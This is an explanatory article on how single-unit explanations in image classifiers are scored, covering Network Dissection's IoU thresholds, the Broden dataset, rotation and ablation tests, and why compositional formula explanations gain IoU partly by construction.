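# How explanations of single neurons in image classifiers are scored, and why compositional explanations need standard metrics

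## Units, labelled images and the counts behind every score

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a category, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each turn the output of the layer below into a new set of numbers. Training adjusts the rules for computing these numbers until the network returns the right categories, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each part of the network responds to. Neuron explanation is the branch of interpretability research that tries to do this one component at a time. Researchers attach a short description to a component and then measure how well the description fits. They have proposed many such measures since 2017, and the published scores often cannot be compared, although a large family of these measures uses the same few pixel counts.

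A unit, also called a neuron, is one channel of a convolutional layer. Each channel has a filter, a small block of learned weights, which the network slides across the layer's input, computing one number at every position. A high number means that the pattern around that position matches the filter well. A unit's output for one image is a grid of these numbers, which roughly keeps the layout of the picture. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-16 in detail. This network has 13 convolutional layers, the last of which contains 512 units.

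### From a grid of numbers to a set of pixels

In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another common network, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is reduced to a grid of 7 by 7 numbers, each covering a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. To compare the grid with labelled pixels, researchers first have to enlarge it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest grid values. The enlarged grid is the unit's activation map. They placed each original value at the centre of the image region that can influence it, and warned that a unit may respond to something off centre, which leaves the map misaligned by a few pixels. A map enlarged from 49 numbers also cannot follow the outline of a chair leg, so even a unit that responded only to chairs would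 not match the labelled chairs perfectly.

The map holds continuous values, while a comparison with labels needs a yes or no for each pixel. Zhou and colleagues collected the values that a unit produces at every position in every image of the dataset, and chose the threshold *T* that only 0.5% of them exceed:

$$P(a > T) = 0.005$$

Pixels at or above *T* count as active. Each unit has its own threshold, which is the same for every image, so a unit may be active over a third of one photograph and nowhere in the next two hundred. Setting the threshold per unit also gives every unit roughly the same total number of active pixels, however strong its responses are.

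The 0.5% threshold is a choice, and it affects the resulting explanations. Zhou and colleagues found that fewer units matched objects when they tightened the threshold, and more matched generic concepts such as colours and textures when they loosened it. At a loose threshold, "brown" was the best match for both a unit sensitive to paintings and a unit sensitive to horses. Bau and colleagues later used the top 1%, and some researchers divide the whole span of a unit's activations into several ranges. So "active" is only defined once a paper states its activation range, the interval of values it counts as active.

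### Concept masks and overlap

The comparison also requires images in which a person or a program has labelled what appears where. Researchers call this collection the probing dataset, and it need not be the network's training data. A concept mask is a grid of zeros and ones for one concept in one image, with a one at each pixel that carries the concept's label. Masks may overlap. In the dataset of Zhou and colleagues, a pixel on a black cat's front leg belongs to "cat", "leg" and "black" at once, and a scene label such as "street" covers the entire image.

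Explaining a unit by a concept, then, means claiming that the unit's active pixels roughly coincide with the pixels labelled with that concept. Network Dissection, the 2017 method, gives each unit the single concept that coincides best. Later methods also allow logical formulas such as "tennis court OR baseball field", and build the formula's mask by combining the masks of its parts pixel by pixel. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, call what these methods look for "spatial alignment". This term claims less than "meaning" and is probably better, because a unit can align with tennis courts by responding to white lines on a flat surface.

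The usual measure of alignment is Intersection over Union (IoU), the number of pixels that are both active and labelled divided by the number that are at least one of the two. Suppose an image has six pixels, the unit is active on the first three, and the first, second and fourth are labelled with the concept. Two pixels are both active and labelled, and four are at least one of the two, so the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. The IoU is 1 when the active and labelled pixels are the same, and 0 when they don't overlap.

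Over a whole dataset, one adds up the counts first and divides once at the end. With *M(x)* for the active pixels of image *x* and *L(x)* for the labelled ones,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

This differs from averaging a separate IoU for each image. If the unit fires on an image with no tennis court, the active pixels add to the denominator but not the numerator, so false alarms anywhere in the dataset lower the score. Zhou and colleagues' images came from several collections, not all of which had labels for every type of concept. For a material, for example, they count only images with at least one labelled material, so that a missing label isn't treated as a missing concept.

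### Where a unit fires, on which images, and to what effect

IoU is based on where in an image a unit fires. Other measures can cover which images the unit fires on, regardless of location, and whether the network's decisions depend on it. The same unit can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

Bau and colleagues studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes, such as airfields and hangars, from data with no label for airplanes. The concept that best matched its unit 150 was nevertheless "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0%. The unit outlines airplanes poorly, since more than nine tenths of the pixels that are either active or part of an airplane are not both. But the researchers also tested whether the unit's highest value in each image passed a single threshold. This test separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, with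 85.6% balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing earns 50%. The two figures come from different sets of images, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

Averages over many units look similar. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) examined the last layer of a ResNet-18, using single-concept explanations for its units. On average, a unit was active on 15% of the pixels labelled with its concept, but its active area overlapped the label in 58% of the images containing that concept.

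Whether the network depends on a unit is a causal question, so answering it requires intervening on the network. Bau and colleagues forced chosen units to output zero, left everything else unchanged, and tested how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. For "ski resort", removing the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 53.5%, where chance is 50%. The four units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, which are plausible cues for a ski resort. Removing the same twenty units only reduced accuracy over all 365 scene classes from 53.3% to 52.6%, so measuring overall accuracy alone would miss the effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports the same pattern when one unit is removed at a time, with little damage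 overall and significant damage to a subset of classes.

Overlap doesn't establish any of this, because a unit could match "snow" closely while the later layers give its output almost no weight. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) formally distinguish two kinds of explanation. An input-based explanation approximates the function from an image to the unit's activation, and an output-based one approximates the function from the unit's activation to the network's output. They consider both equally important but note that most existing explanations are input-based. A high score for an input-based explanation is no evidence about the unit's effect on the output.

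### A toy unit

An invented example makes the arithmetic of the pixel scores easy to follow. The probing dataset has 100,000 pixels in all, and the unit is active on 500 of them, the usual 0.5%. The label "tennis court" covers 1,000 pixels, of which 200 are active. Those numbers fix everything else:

| | Tennis court | Not tennis court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Not active | 800 | 98,700 | 99,500 |
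| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The union is 200 + 300 + 800 = 1,300 pixels, so the IoU is 200/1,300, or 0.154. Two other scores divide the same 200 pixels by different totals. Dividing by the 1,000 labelled pixels gives 0.20, the share of the tennis court label that the unit picks up. Dividing by the 500 active pixels gives 0.40, the share of the unit's active pixels that the label accounts for, which leaves 300 unexplained. The IoU combines both kinds of failure, labelled pixels that the unit misses and active pixels that the label doesn't explain, into one number.

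La Rosa and colleagues call the first share Detection Accuracy and the second Activation Coverage. An older score that counts images is also called Detection Accuracy, so the pixel version needs a qualifier, as in "Detection Accuracy, pixel form". The terms "precision" and "recall" are also ambiguous because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, they swap depending on what is treated as the prediction. The 0.40 is the recall if the explanation is used to predict the unit's activity, and the precision if the unit is used to detect tennis courts.

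None of the three scores uses the largest cell in the table, the 98,700 pixels that are neither active nor labelled. Leaving these pixels out makes sense because, if agreement on them counted as success, "tennis court" would be right on 98.9% of the dataset, and a label that covered no pixels would do better, at 99.5%.

An IoU of 0.154 is far above chance. If the 500 active pixels had landed at random, about 5 would have fallen on tennis courts, for an IoU near 0.003. The highest IoU this unit could reach with this label is 0.5, because 500 active pixels can cover at most half of the 1,000 labelled ones. With a label that covers 10,000 pixels, as "sky" might, the highest is 0.05. A low IoU for a large concept may be due more to the threshold, which sets the number of active pixels, than to the unit.

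IoU also doesn't show which way an explanation fails, because swapping the two shares leaves it unchanged. Here, 1/IoU = 1/0.20 + 1/0.40 − 1 = 6.5 in either order. The following table adds three more invented labels for the same unit.

| Label | Labelled pixels | Labelled and active | IoU | Share of label active | Share of activity labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis court | 1,000 | 200 | 0.154 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
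| Tennis net | 250 | 100 | 0.154 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Outdoors | 50,000 | 500 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Umpire's chair | 10 | 10 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

"Tennis court" and "tennis net" have the same IoU, though the court label covers twice as much of the unit's activity. A researcher who looked only at the share of activity labelled would pick "outdoors", which is true of every active pixel but nearly useless as a description. One who looked only at the share of the label that is active would pick "umpire's chair", which scores perfectly because all ten of its pixels are active. La Rosa and colleagues want the scores reported together, since each "has its weak spot when taken in isolation".

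The three pixel scores together do not measure how many images of a concept the unit responds to. Suppose the 100,000 pixels make up 100 images, and ten of them contain 100 pixels of tennis court each. The 200 active court pixels could be spread evenly, with 20 in each of the ten images, or they could fill the court in two images and be absent from the other eight. Every number in the first row of the table is the same in both cases, but the unit responds to all ten courts in the first case and only two in the second.

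The choice of score can reverse a published comparison. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) explained 2,048 units of a bird-species classifier, using concept masks from two kinds of segmentation model, which label pixels automatically. One kind could recognise only a fixed list of everyday concepts, while the other, part of the paper's own method, accepted any concepts the user named. For the highest activations, the fixed-list explanations had higher average Activation Coverage than the paper's own (0.674 against 0.188), but lower pixel-level Detection Accuracy (0.033 against 0.131) and lower IoU (0.029 against 0.077). The fixed-list explanations used concepts such as "bird" and "animal", which in bird photographs cover most of the pixels where a unit fires, but also a great many where it does not.

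## Network Dissection: one concept for each unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labelling of units, which people had been doing by hand. For *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), three raters looked at the image patches that activated each unit most strongly and wrote a short phrase for what they saw. The study concluded that a network trained only to recognise scenes, without object labels, contains reliable object detectors. Raters can't keep up with networks that have thousands of units, so *Network Dissection* replaced the written phrase with a search through a fixed list of labelled concepts. The paper by Zhou and colleagues is the longer journal version of the same work.

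### The procedure and its two cut-offs

For each unit, the method finds the active pixels at the 0.5% threshold and computes their IoU with each of 1,197 concepts. It keeps the concept with the highest IoU, and the unit counts as a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The method requires no training, so it works on any convolutional network. To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that have at least one detector, and they call this number the layer's "unique detectors". Ten units that all match "sky" add only one to the total.

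The reasons for the two cut-offs are fairly weak. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.5% because they wanted a tight threshold that would show a unit's more specific preferences. They tried values from 0.25% to 4% on AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, and saw the shift towards colours and textures at the higher percentages.

Part of that drift is arithmetic, because the threshold limits the IoU of large concepts. For a concept that covers a share *p* of the pixels, where *p* is more than 0.5%,

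$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{0.005}{p}$$

At the tight threshold of 0.5%, a concept must cover less than 12.5% of the pixels to score an IoU above 0.04. At a threshold of 4%, the maximum IoU rises to 0.04/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of pixels the concept covers, so any concept that covers less than all of them can pass. Broden, the method's labelled dataset, divides all pixels among eleven colours, so the average colour covers about 9% of them. A colour with that coverage can reach an IoU of at most 0.055 at the tight threshold and 0.44 at the loose one. "Brown" does well at loose thresholds partly because the tight one nearly rules it out before any unit is scored. A tight threshold does separate a horse unit from a painting unit, but it would also hide a unit that did respond to brown.

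Bau and colleagues report that cut-offs other than 0.04 change the number of detectors in every network but leave the ranking of the networks stable. That is a reasonable defence of using the count to compare networks, but not of calling a particular unit a "detector". The 0.04 cut-off is a low bar for that word, since a unit reaches it when it is active on only 7.7% of the concept's pixels and only 7.7% of its active pixels carry the label. Still, for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, this overlap is about fifteen times what random placement would give.

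### Broden

These scores rely on Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections and colour labels from a program.

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | Whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | Pixels |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | Pixels |
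| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | Pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | Computed | 59,250 | Pixels |

Network Dissection merged synonyms across the collections so that each concept corresponds to one English word, and ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top". It also blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. The rows add up to 1,376, more than the stated total of 1,197, presumably because some words count in more than one category.

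Since masks overlap, a unit can match several concepts, and it is labelled with the one that has the highest IoU. But each concept's IoU is computed only on images with some label of the same category, so the score for "chequered" depends only on the texture photographs, and the score for "window" only on images with labelled objects. If a unit fires on the window grids of office buildings, any active area outside the "window" label lowers the score for "window" but doesn't affect the score for "chequered". Bau and colleagues show a unit of this kind in AlexNet's fourth layer, which human annotators called a "windows" detector and the method labelled "chequered". They don't say what caused the disagreement, but the scoring rule would favour the texture.

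Whole-image labels change what the overlap score measures. Suppose a unit fires on the bed in every bedroom photograph and nowhere else, and the bed fills 15% of each picture. The label "bedroom" covers every pixel of these pictures, so the union is the whole picture and the IoU is 0.15. If another unit fires only on the bedside lamp in each of these photographs, and the lamp fills 2% of the picture, its IoU with "bedroom" is 0.02. That is too low for the unit to count as a detector, though both units identify bedrooms perfectly. With a whole-image label, the IoU can't exceed the share of the picture that the unit fills. It also doesn't depend on where the unit fires within the picture, because an active pixel on the ceiling counts as much as one on the bed. The effect is probably milder for textures, since a photograph of a texture tends to show it nearly everywhere.

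Broden lacks some concepts altogether. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "the corner of a room", which is also hard to name. They add that a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools would get a low score on "chair". A low score can therefore mean that the vocabulary has no word for what the unit detects.

### The check against human raters

Zhou and colleagues tested the labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, using raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They started with the phrases people had written for the 2014 study. New raters judged whether each phrase was valid, and the units whose phrases passed counted as "interpretable". Raters then saw fifteen images for each of these units, with the most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of them. Each phrase came from either the human descriptions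 or Network Dissection, and the raters didn't know which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Approval of human phrases | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels do best in the last layer, where most of the interesting units are, but even there they score below the human phrases overall. Approval varies widely between types of concept. In the fifth layer, raters approved 75% of the method's object labels but only 39% of its texture labels, compared with 96% of the human phrases for the texture units. Scenes are the only type where the method scored higher than people, with 86% against 81%.

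These figures probably overstate how well the method works. They leave out the units that people could not describe, 62 of the 256 in the last layer, although Network Dissection assigns a best concept to those too. And the raters saw only the images that activated a unit most strongly, so they could approve a label that did not fit the rest of the top 0.5%.

### Single units against random directions

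A layer with 256 units represents each position in an image as 256 numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. These axes are not obviously special. One could instead measure along another direction, which is a weighted mixture of all the units, and earlier work had found such mixtures as easy to interpret as single units. If that were right, explaining units one by one would be rather arbitrary.

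Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the space of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation replaced the units with 256 random mixtures of them, at right angles to each other. When they ran Network Dissection on the mixtures, they found 80% fewer unique detectors than in the original layer. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the angle grew.

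A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated version. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained everything above them from scratch. The retrained network reached 51.9% accuracy with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both.

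So in these networks, units line up with nameable concepts better than arbitrary directions do. The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many detectors the 0.04 cut-off lets through by itself, since a fifth of the unique detectors remain in directions that had no special role in training.

The result doesn't hold for every architecture. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, reran the experiment on three networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50. The number stayed about the same in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and it went up in a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function there.

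A ReLU replaces negative values with zero and acts on each unit separately. Reordering the units or rescaling them by positive factors before the ReLU can be matched by a change after it, but a general rotation can't, so the unit axes are special in a network with ReLUs. Without the ReLU, the next layer could compensate for any mixing of the units, and training would do little to favor one set of axes. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this may justify studying single units, but only in layers with certain activation functions. Both networks without the final ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so researchers should expect to find fewer when they dissect such a layer.

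### Layers and networks

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, while objects and parts become common in the fifth. The human check shows the same trend. Of the units that people could interpret, 2 matched objects in the first layer and 114 in the last. Using masks from a segmentation model, Bau and colleagues found a similar pattern in a VGG-16 in 2020. Its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and 22 kinds of part, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier.

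Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of different architectures and found that ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects. The 2017 papers suggest that this is because a scene consists of several objects, which makes object detectors useful. Broden may also contribute to the difference, since all its scene labels and many of its object labels come from ADE, which is a collection of scenes.

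VGG ranks first instead if one divides the number of unique detectors by the number of units. Zhou and colleagues preferred the undivided count as a measure of how many concepts a network covers, but listed its bias towards large networks among the method's weaknesses. Their experiment on width shows this bias, since widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add a significant number of unique detectors.

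The number of detectors is also a poor guide to how well a network performs. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values in each layer during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour.

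### Removing units

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues reported that units which respond selectively to one class matter no more to overall accuracy than other units, and warned that studying them might be misleading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* confirmed the result for overall accuracy, but also measured accuracy on individual classes. Removing one bed-selective unit from an AlexNet trained on scenes lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Removing random directions instead of units lowered accuracy on single classes less, which agrees with the rotation experiment.

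The ski-resort result from the 2020 study is typical of its network. Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for all 365 scene classes, ranking the units on training images and measuring the loss of accuracy on separate images. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered the network's accuracy at telling that class from the others to 53.0% on average, close to chance. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by 3.6% on average. For ski resorts, the network still had 77.7% accuracy with only the 20 units, but its accuracy over all 365 classes was 2.1%.

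The removal experiments give the labels some support. The 2020 study found that units important to many classes also tend to have a higher IoU with their concept. The 2018 experiments used a unit's IoU scores with all the concepts to predict which of the 365 classes would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. The prediction was right for 38.67% of units in networks not used to train the predictor. That is far better than chance, so the scores do carry information about a unit's role. But removing a unit does not test whether its label is correct. If the unit labelled "snow" really responds to any large white surface, removing it would reduce accuracy on ski resorts just as much.

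### Are they detectors?

The strongest challenge is to the word "detector". In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) judged supposed object detectors by two measures from signal detection. The hit rate is the share of images with the object that the unit responds to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without the object that it responds to. A good detector needs a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. Gale and colleagues found poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates, and concluded that image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

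The 2020 unit-removal study doesn't cite this critique, which appeared the same year, but its airplane unit is a useful test case. The unit's 85.6% is a balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rate (the share of airplane images it responds to) and the share of other images it doesn't respond to. If both are 85.6%, the false-alarm rate is 14.4%. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so a sample of 100,000 images with equal numbers from each class would include 200 airplanes. The unit would respond to about 171 of them and to about 14,400 other images, so only one response in 85 would be to an airplane. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more airplanes.

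On that evidence, Gale and colleagues are right to object to the word "detector". "Best-matching concept" would be a more accurate name for what Network Dissection finds. Someone who wanted to find airplanes could not rely on this unit, and the researchers chose it as an example, so the average unit is probably worse. This doesn't contradict the removal experiments, because later layers combine hundreds of units, and a unit that is only a weak signal of snow can still matter a great deal in combination with others.

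Some of the false alarms may also occur because a unit responds to more than one concept, which a single label can't express. Bau and colleagues show one GoogLeNet unit that is active on both horses and dogs, and another that is active on both white ellipsoids and jets. If the first unit is scored as a horse detector, its activations on dogs count as errors.

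## Compositional explanations: formulas scored by what they maximise

A unit that responds to both horses and dogs fits "horse OR dog" better than either word alone. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) therefore extended the search from single concepts to logical formulas. It kept the rest of Network Dissection, including the active pixels, the concept masks and the IoU.

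### The formulas and the search

Every labelled concept is a formula of length 1. New formulas are made by joining two formulas with AND or OR, or by putting NOT in front of one. "Water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" leaves out the blue ones.

Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach the next one (AND, OR, AND NOT), which give about 12 billion formulas of length 3, though many are reorderings of each other. That is far too many to score, so they used beam search. The search first computes the IoU of every single concept and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then attaches every concept to each of those ten in each of the three ways, which gives about 33,000 formulas of length 2, and again keeps the top ten. It repeats this step up to a maximum length and returns the formula with the highest IoU.

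Each step adds only one concept, so the search can't produce a formula such as "(bed AND bedroom) OR (sofa AND living room)" at any length. It also drops a formula that ranks eleventh at one step, even if the next concept would have made it the best. La Rosa and Gilpin later found that 10 to 40% of earlier compositional explanations were not the best available.

Mu and Andreas explained the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. They probed the units with images from ADE20K, one of the datasets that make up Broden. The images had labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours.

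### What the longer formulas found

The mean IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, a rise of 68%. It hardly improved beyond ten concepts. Across 27 of the units listed individually in the paper's appendix, the mean is about 0.060 at length 1, 0.089 at length 3 and 0.103 at length 10, so the first two added concepts account for about two thirds of the increase. Individual units differ a great deal, as these examples from the appendix show.

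| Unit | Best single concept | IoU | Best formula found at length 3 | IoU | IoU at length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard | 0.057 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 16 | ice skating rink | 0.031 | ice skating rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| 5 | shelf | 0.033 | slum OR toilet OR pantry | 0.062 | 0.074 |
| 24 | fireplace | 0.053 | fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit | 0.058 | 0.060 |

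Unit 7 seems to respond to fields of plants in general, which the formula describes much better than "vineyard". For unit 5, the best formula doesn't contain the best single concept, so a longer formula isn't always a refinement of the shorter one. Mu and Andreas describe this unit as responding to debris, which the dataset has no label for. For unit 24, adding seven more concepts to the first three raises the IoU by only 0.002.

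Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units, along with their length-10 formulas, to find out whether units learn real abstractions or fire for unrelated things. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words are related in meaning, such as words for towers. Another 28 had formulas whose words are unrelated in meaning but seemed to share a visual pattern, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which appears to describe vertical rails. The remaining ten had formulas of the form "A AND NOT B", such as water that isn't blue.

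These judgements depend on the images as well as the formulas. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" counts as coherent because somebody looked at the images and noticed the rails, but a unit that fires for three unrelated things would have the same kind of formula. Unit 18, with the formula "badlands OR needleleaf forest OR slot machine", is judged "polysemantic", but the formula doesn't show whether slot machines activate the unit strongly or hardly at all.

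In a published review of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), a NeurIPS reviewer asked how often different units receive the same formula, and the paper's final appendix gives the counts. At length 1, "pool table" was the best concept for 15 units and "house" for 12, and only 42% of the concepts found belonged to a single unit. At length 3, 97% of the formulas belonged to a single unit, and at length 10 all of them did. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence of "significant specialization in neuron function". That seems too strong, because with billions of possible formulas, two units that behave almost identically would rarely get the same one. The appendix lists "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" as different explanations, though their units may differ very little.

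### Why the score favours length

The set of formulas of up to ten concepts includes every formula of up to three and every single concept, so allowing longer formulas can't lower the highest IoU in the set. Beam search doesn't examine every formula, but the same is true of the highest IoU it finds if it keeps the best shorter formula as a candidate.

This only shows that the score can't fall. To see why it nearly always rises, suppose that the current formula has an intersection of *I* pixels with the unit's active area and a union of *U* pixels. Now add a concept by OR that doesn't overlap the formula, with *a* active pixels and *b* inactive ones. The *a* pixels join the intersection. They were already in the union, since the union contains every active pixel, so only the *b* pixels enlarge it:

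$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{new}} = \frac{I + a}{U + b}$$

This is higher than *I/U* exactly when

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{I}{U}$$

The new concept can fit the unit poorly and still raise the IoU, as long as its ratio of newly matched to newly unmatched pixels is higher than the current IoU.

The toy unit has 500 active pixels, and "tennis court" gives it an IoU of 200/1,300, or 0.154. Suppose "baseball field" covers 1,000 other pixels, of which 150 are active. Its ratio of active to inactive pixels is 150/850, or 0.176, which is slightly above 0.154, so adding it raises the IoU. The IoU of "tennis court OR baseball field" is 350/2,150, or 0.163. The formula accounts for 350 of the unit's 500 active pixels instead of 200, a considerable increase in coverage for a small increase in IoU.

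Real units start at an IoU much lower than 0.154. At an IoU of 0.05, adding a new concept raises the score if it has more than one matched pixel for every 20 unmatched ones. A concept of 1,000 pixels therefore raises the score if the unit is active on 48 of them, even though it is inactive on the other 95%. But 48 pixels is almost ten times the number expected by chance, since a unit is active on only 0.5% of all pixels, so a typical concept unrelated to the unit would lower the score. The requirement also gets stricter as the formula improves, and at an IoU of 0.10 the same concept would need 91 active pixels.

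AND NOT follows the same rule in reverse. Excluding a region helps if its ratio of active to inactive pixels is lower than the current IoU. Suppose 400 of the pixels in "tennis court OR baseball field" are also labelled "shadow", and only 20 of those are active. Adding "AND NOT shadow" gives an IoU of 330/1,770, or 0.186. This exclusion can raise the score even if the unit isn't especially sensitive to shadows. Most long formulas in the appendix contain such exclusions, for example "AND NOT drawer" for a unit that responds to operating rooms.

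If no concepts overlapped, the best formula would be the OR of every concept whose ratio is higher than the final IoU. This gives a natural stopping point, but it doesn't depend on whether the concepts belong together or whether anyone can understand the result.

Rare concepts make this worse. Suppose a scene label covers three photographs of equal size, and the unit is active by chance on a fifth of one of them. That is 6.7% of the label's pixels, enough for the search to add the label to a formula with an IoU of 0.05. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) left out the 12 of ADE20K's 1,105 concepts that had fewer than five examples. But a search that tries every concept at every step has many chances to find accidental matches among the remaining rare ones.

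### Is the evaluation circular?

Makinwa and colleagues object that IoU is used both to generate these explanations and to evaluate them, so the compositional ones score higher "by design". They compared single concepts with length-3 formulas on four networks. The formulas had the higher IoU for every unit in AlexNet and for all but one unit in each of ResNet-18 (99.8% of units), ResNet-50 (99.95%) and DenseNet-161 (99.95%).

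None of the four NeurIPS reviewers raised this problem. One listed the chart of IoU against formula length among the paper's strengths, as a good way to measure how effective the explanations are. Another worried that the heuristic search might miss better formulas, and asked for a test with end users. That test would have addressed the circularity, whereas a better search would only have found formulas with a higher IoU.

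The objection is right about the comparison with Network Dissection. Mu and Andreas report that the 68% rise is statistically significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). But the longer search can't do worse on any unit if it keeps its earlier results, so testing whether the mean went up adds very little. Regression has the same problem, because an extra variable can't worsen a least-squares fit to the data used for fitting. Statisticians deal with this by penalising extra variables or measuring the fit on new data. One could similarly search for formulas on half the images and compute their IoU on the other half. A concept added to a formula because of one unusual photograph would then tend to lower the score.

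Running the compositional search on random directions would also provide a baseline, showing how much of the 68% comes from having more formulas to choose from. Bau and colleagues did this for single concepts when they ran Network Dissection on random directions and found a fifth as many unique detectors.

The objection doesn't show that the longer formulas are bad descriptions. Using the same quantity for the search and the report is harmless in itself, and an IoU of 0.099 is a correct measurement of overlap on those images. Some of the longer formulas are plainly better. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The length-10 formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, excludes football fields and railings, and has an IoU of 0.17, so "bullring" alone is badly misleading. But the length-10 formula also has a higher IoU for unit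 24, where the extra concepts add almost nothing. A higher IoU therefore doesn't by itself mean a better description, and the size of the gain is more informative than whether there was one.

### Evidence from outside the score

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) also criticise the method in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of ways to explain language models. They write that Mu and Andreas didn't check whether the explanations reflect the model accurately or are useful to people, and that it is unclear how much a selected unit affects the output. This is mostly fair, but Mu and Andreas's paper includes two tests that use something other than IoU.

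Mu and Andreas tested whether IoU is related to the network's accuracy. For each unit, they measured how often the network correctly classified the images on which the unit was active. Units with a higher IoU tended to be active on images that the network got right, with a correlation of 0.31 at formula length 10. The search doesn't use accuracy, so this result isn't circular. The correlation increases with formula length, which is some evidence that the added concepts capture something real.

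A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between units, though. It also doesn't show that the explained units cause the correct answers, because a unit might be active mainly on photographs that are easy to classify anyway. Mu and Andreas found the opposite relation, a correlation of −0.60, in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Units with a higher IoU were active on examples that the model tended to get wrong. They think the concepts in that experiment, mostly single words, could only describe crude shortcuts. Whether a high IoU goes with good performance therefore depends on the list of concepts, so accuracy can't be a general check on explanations.

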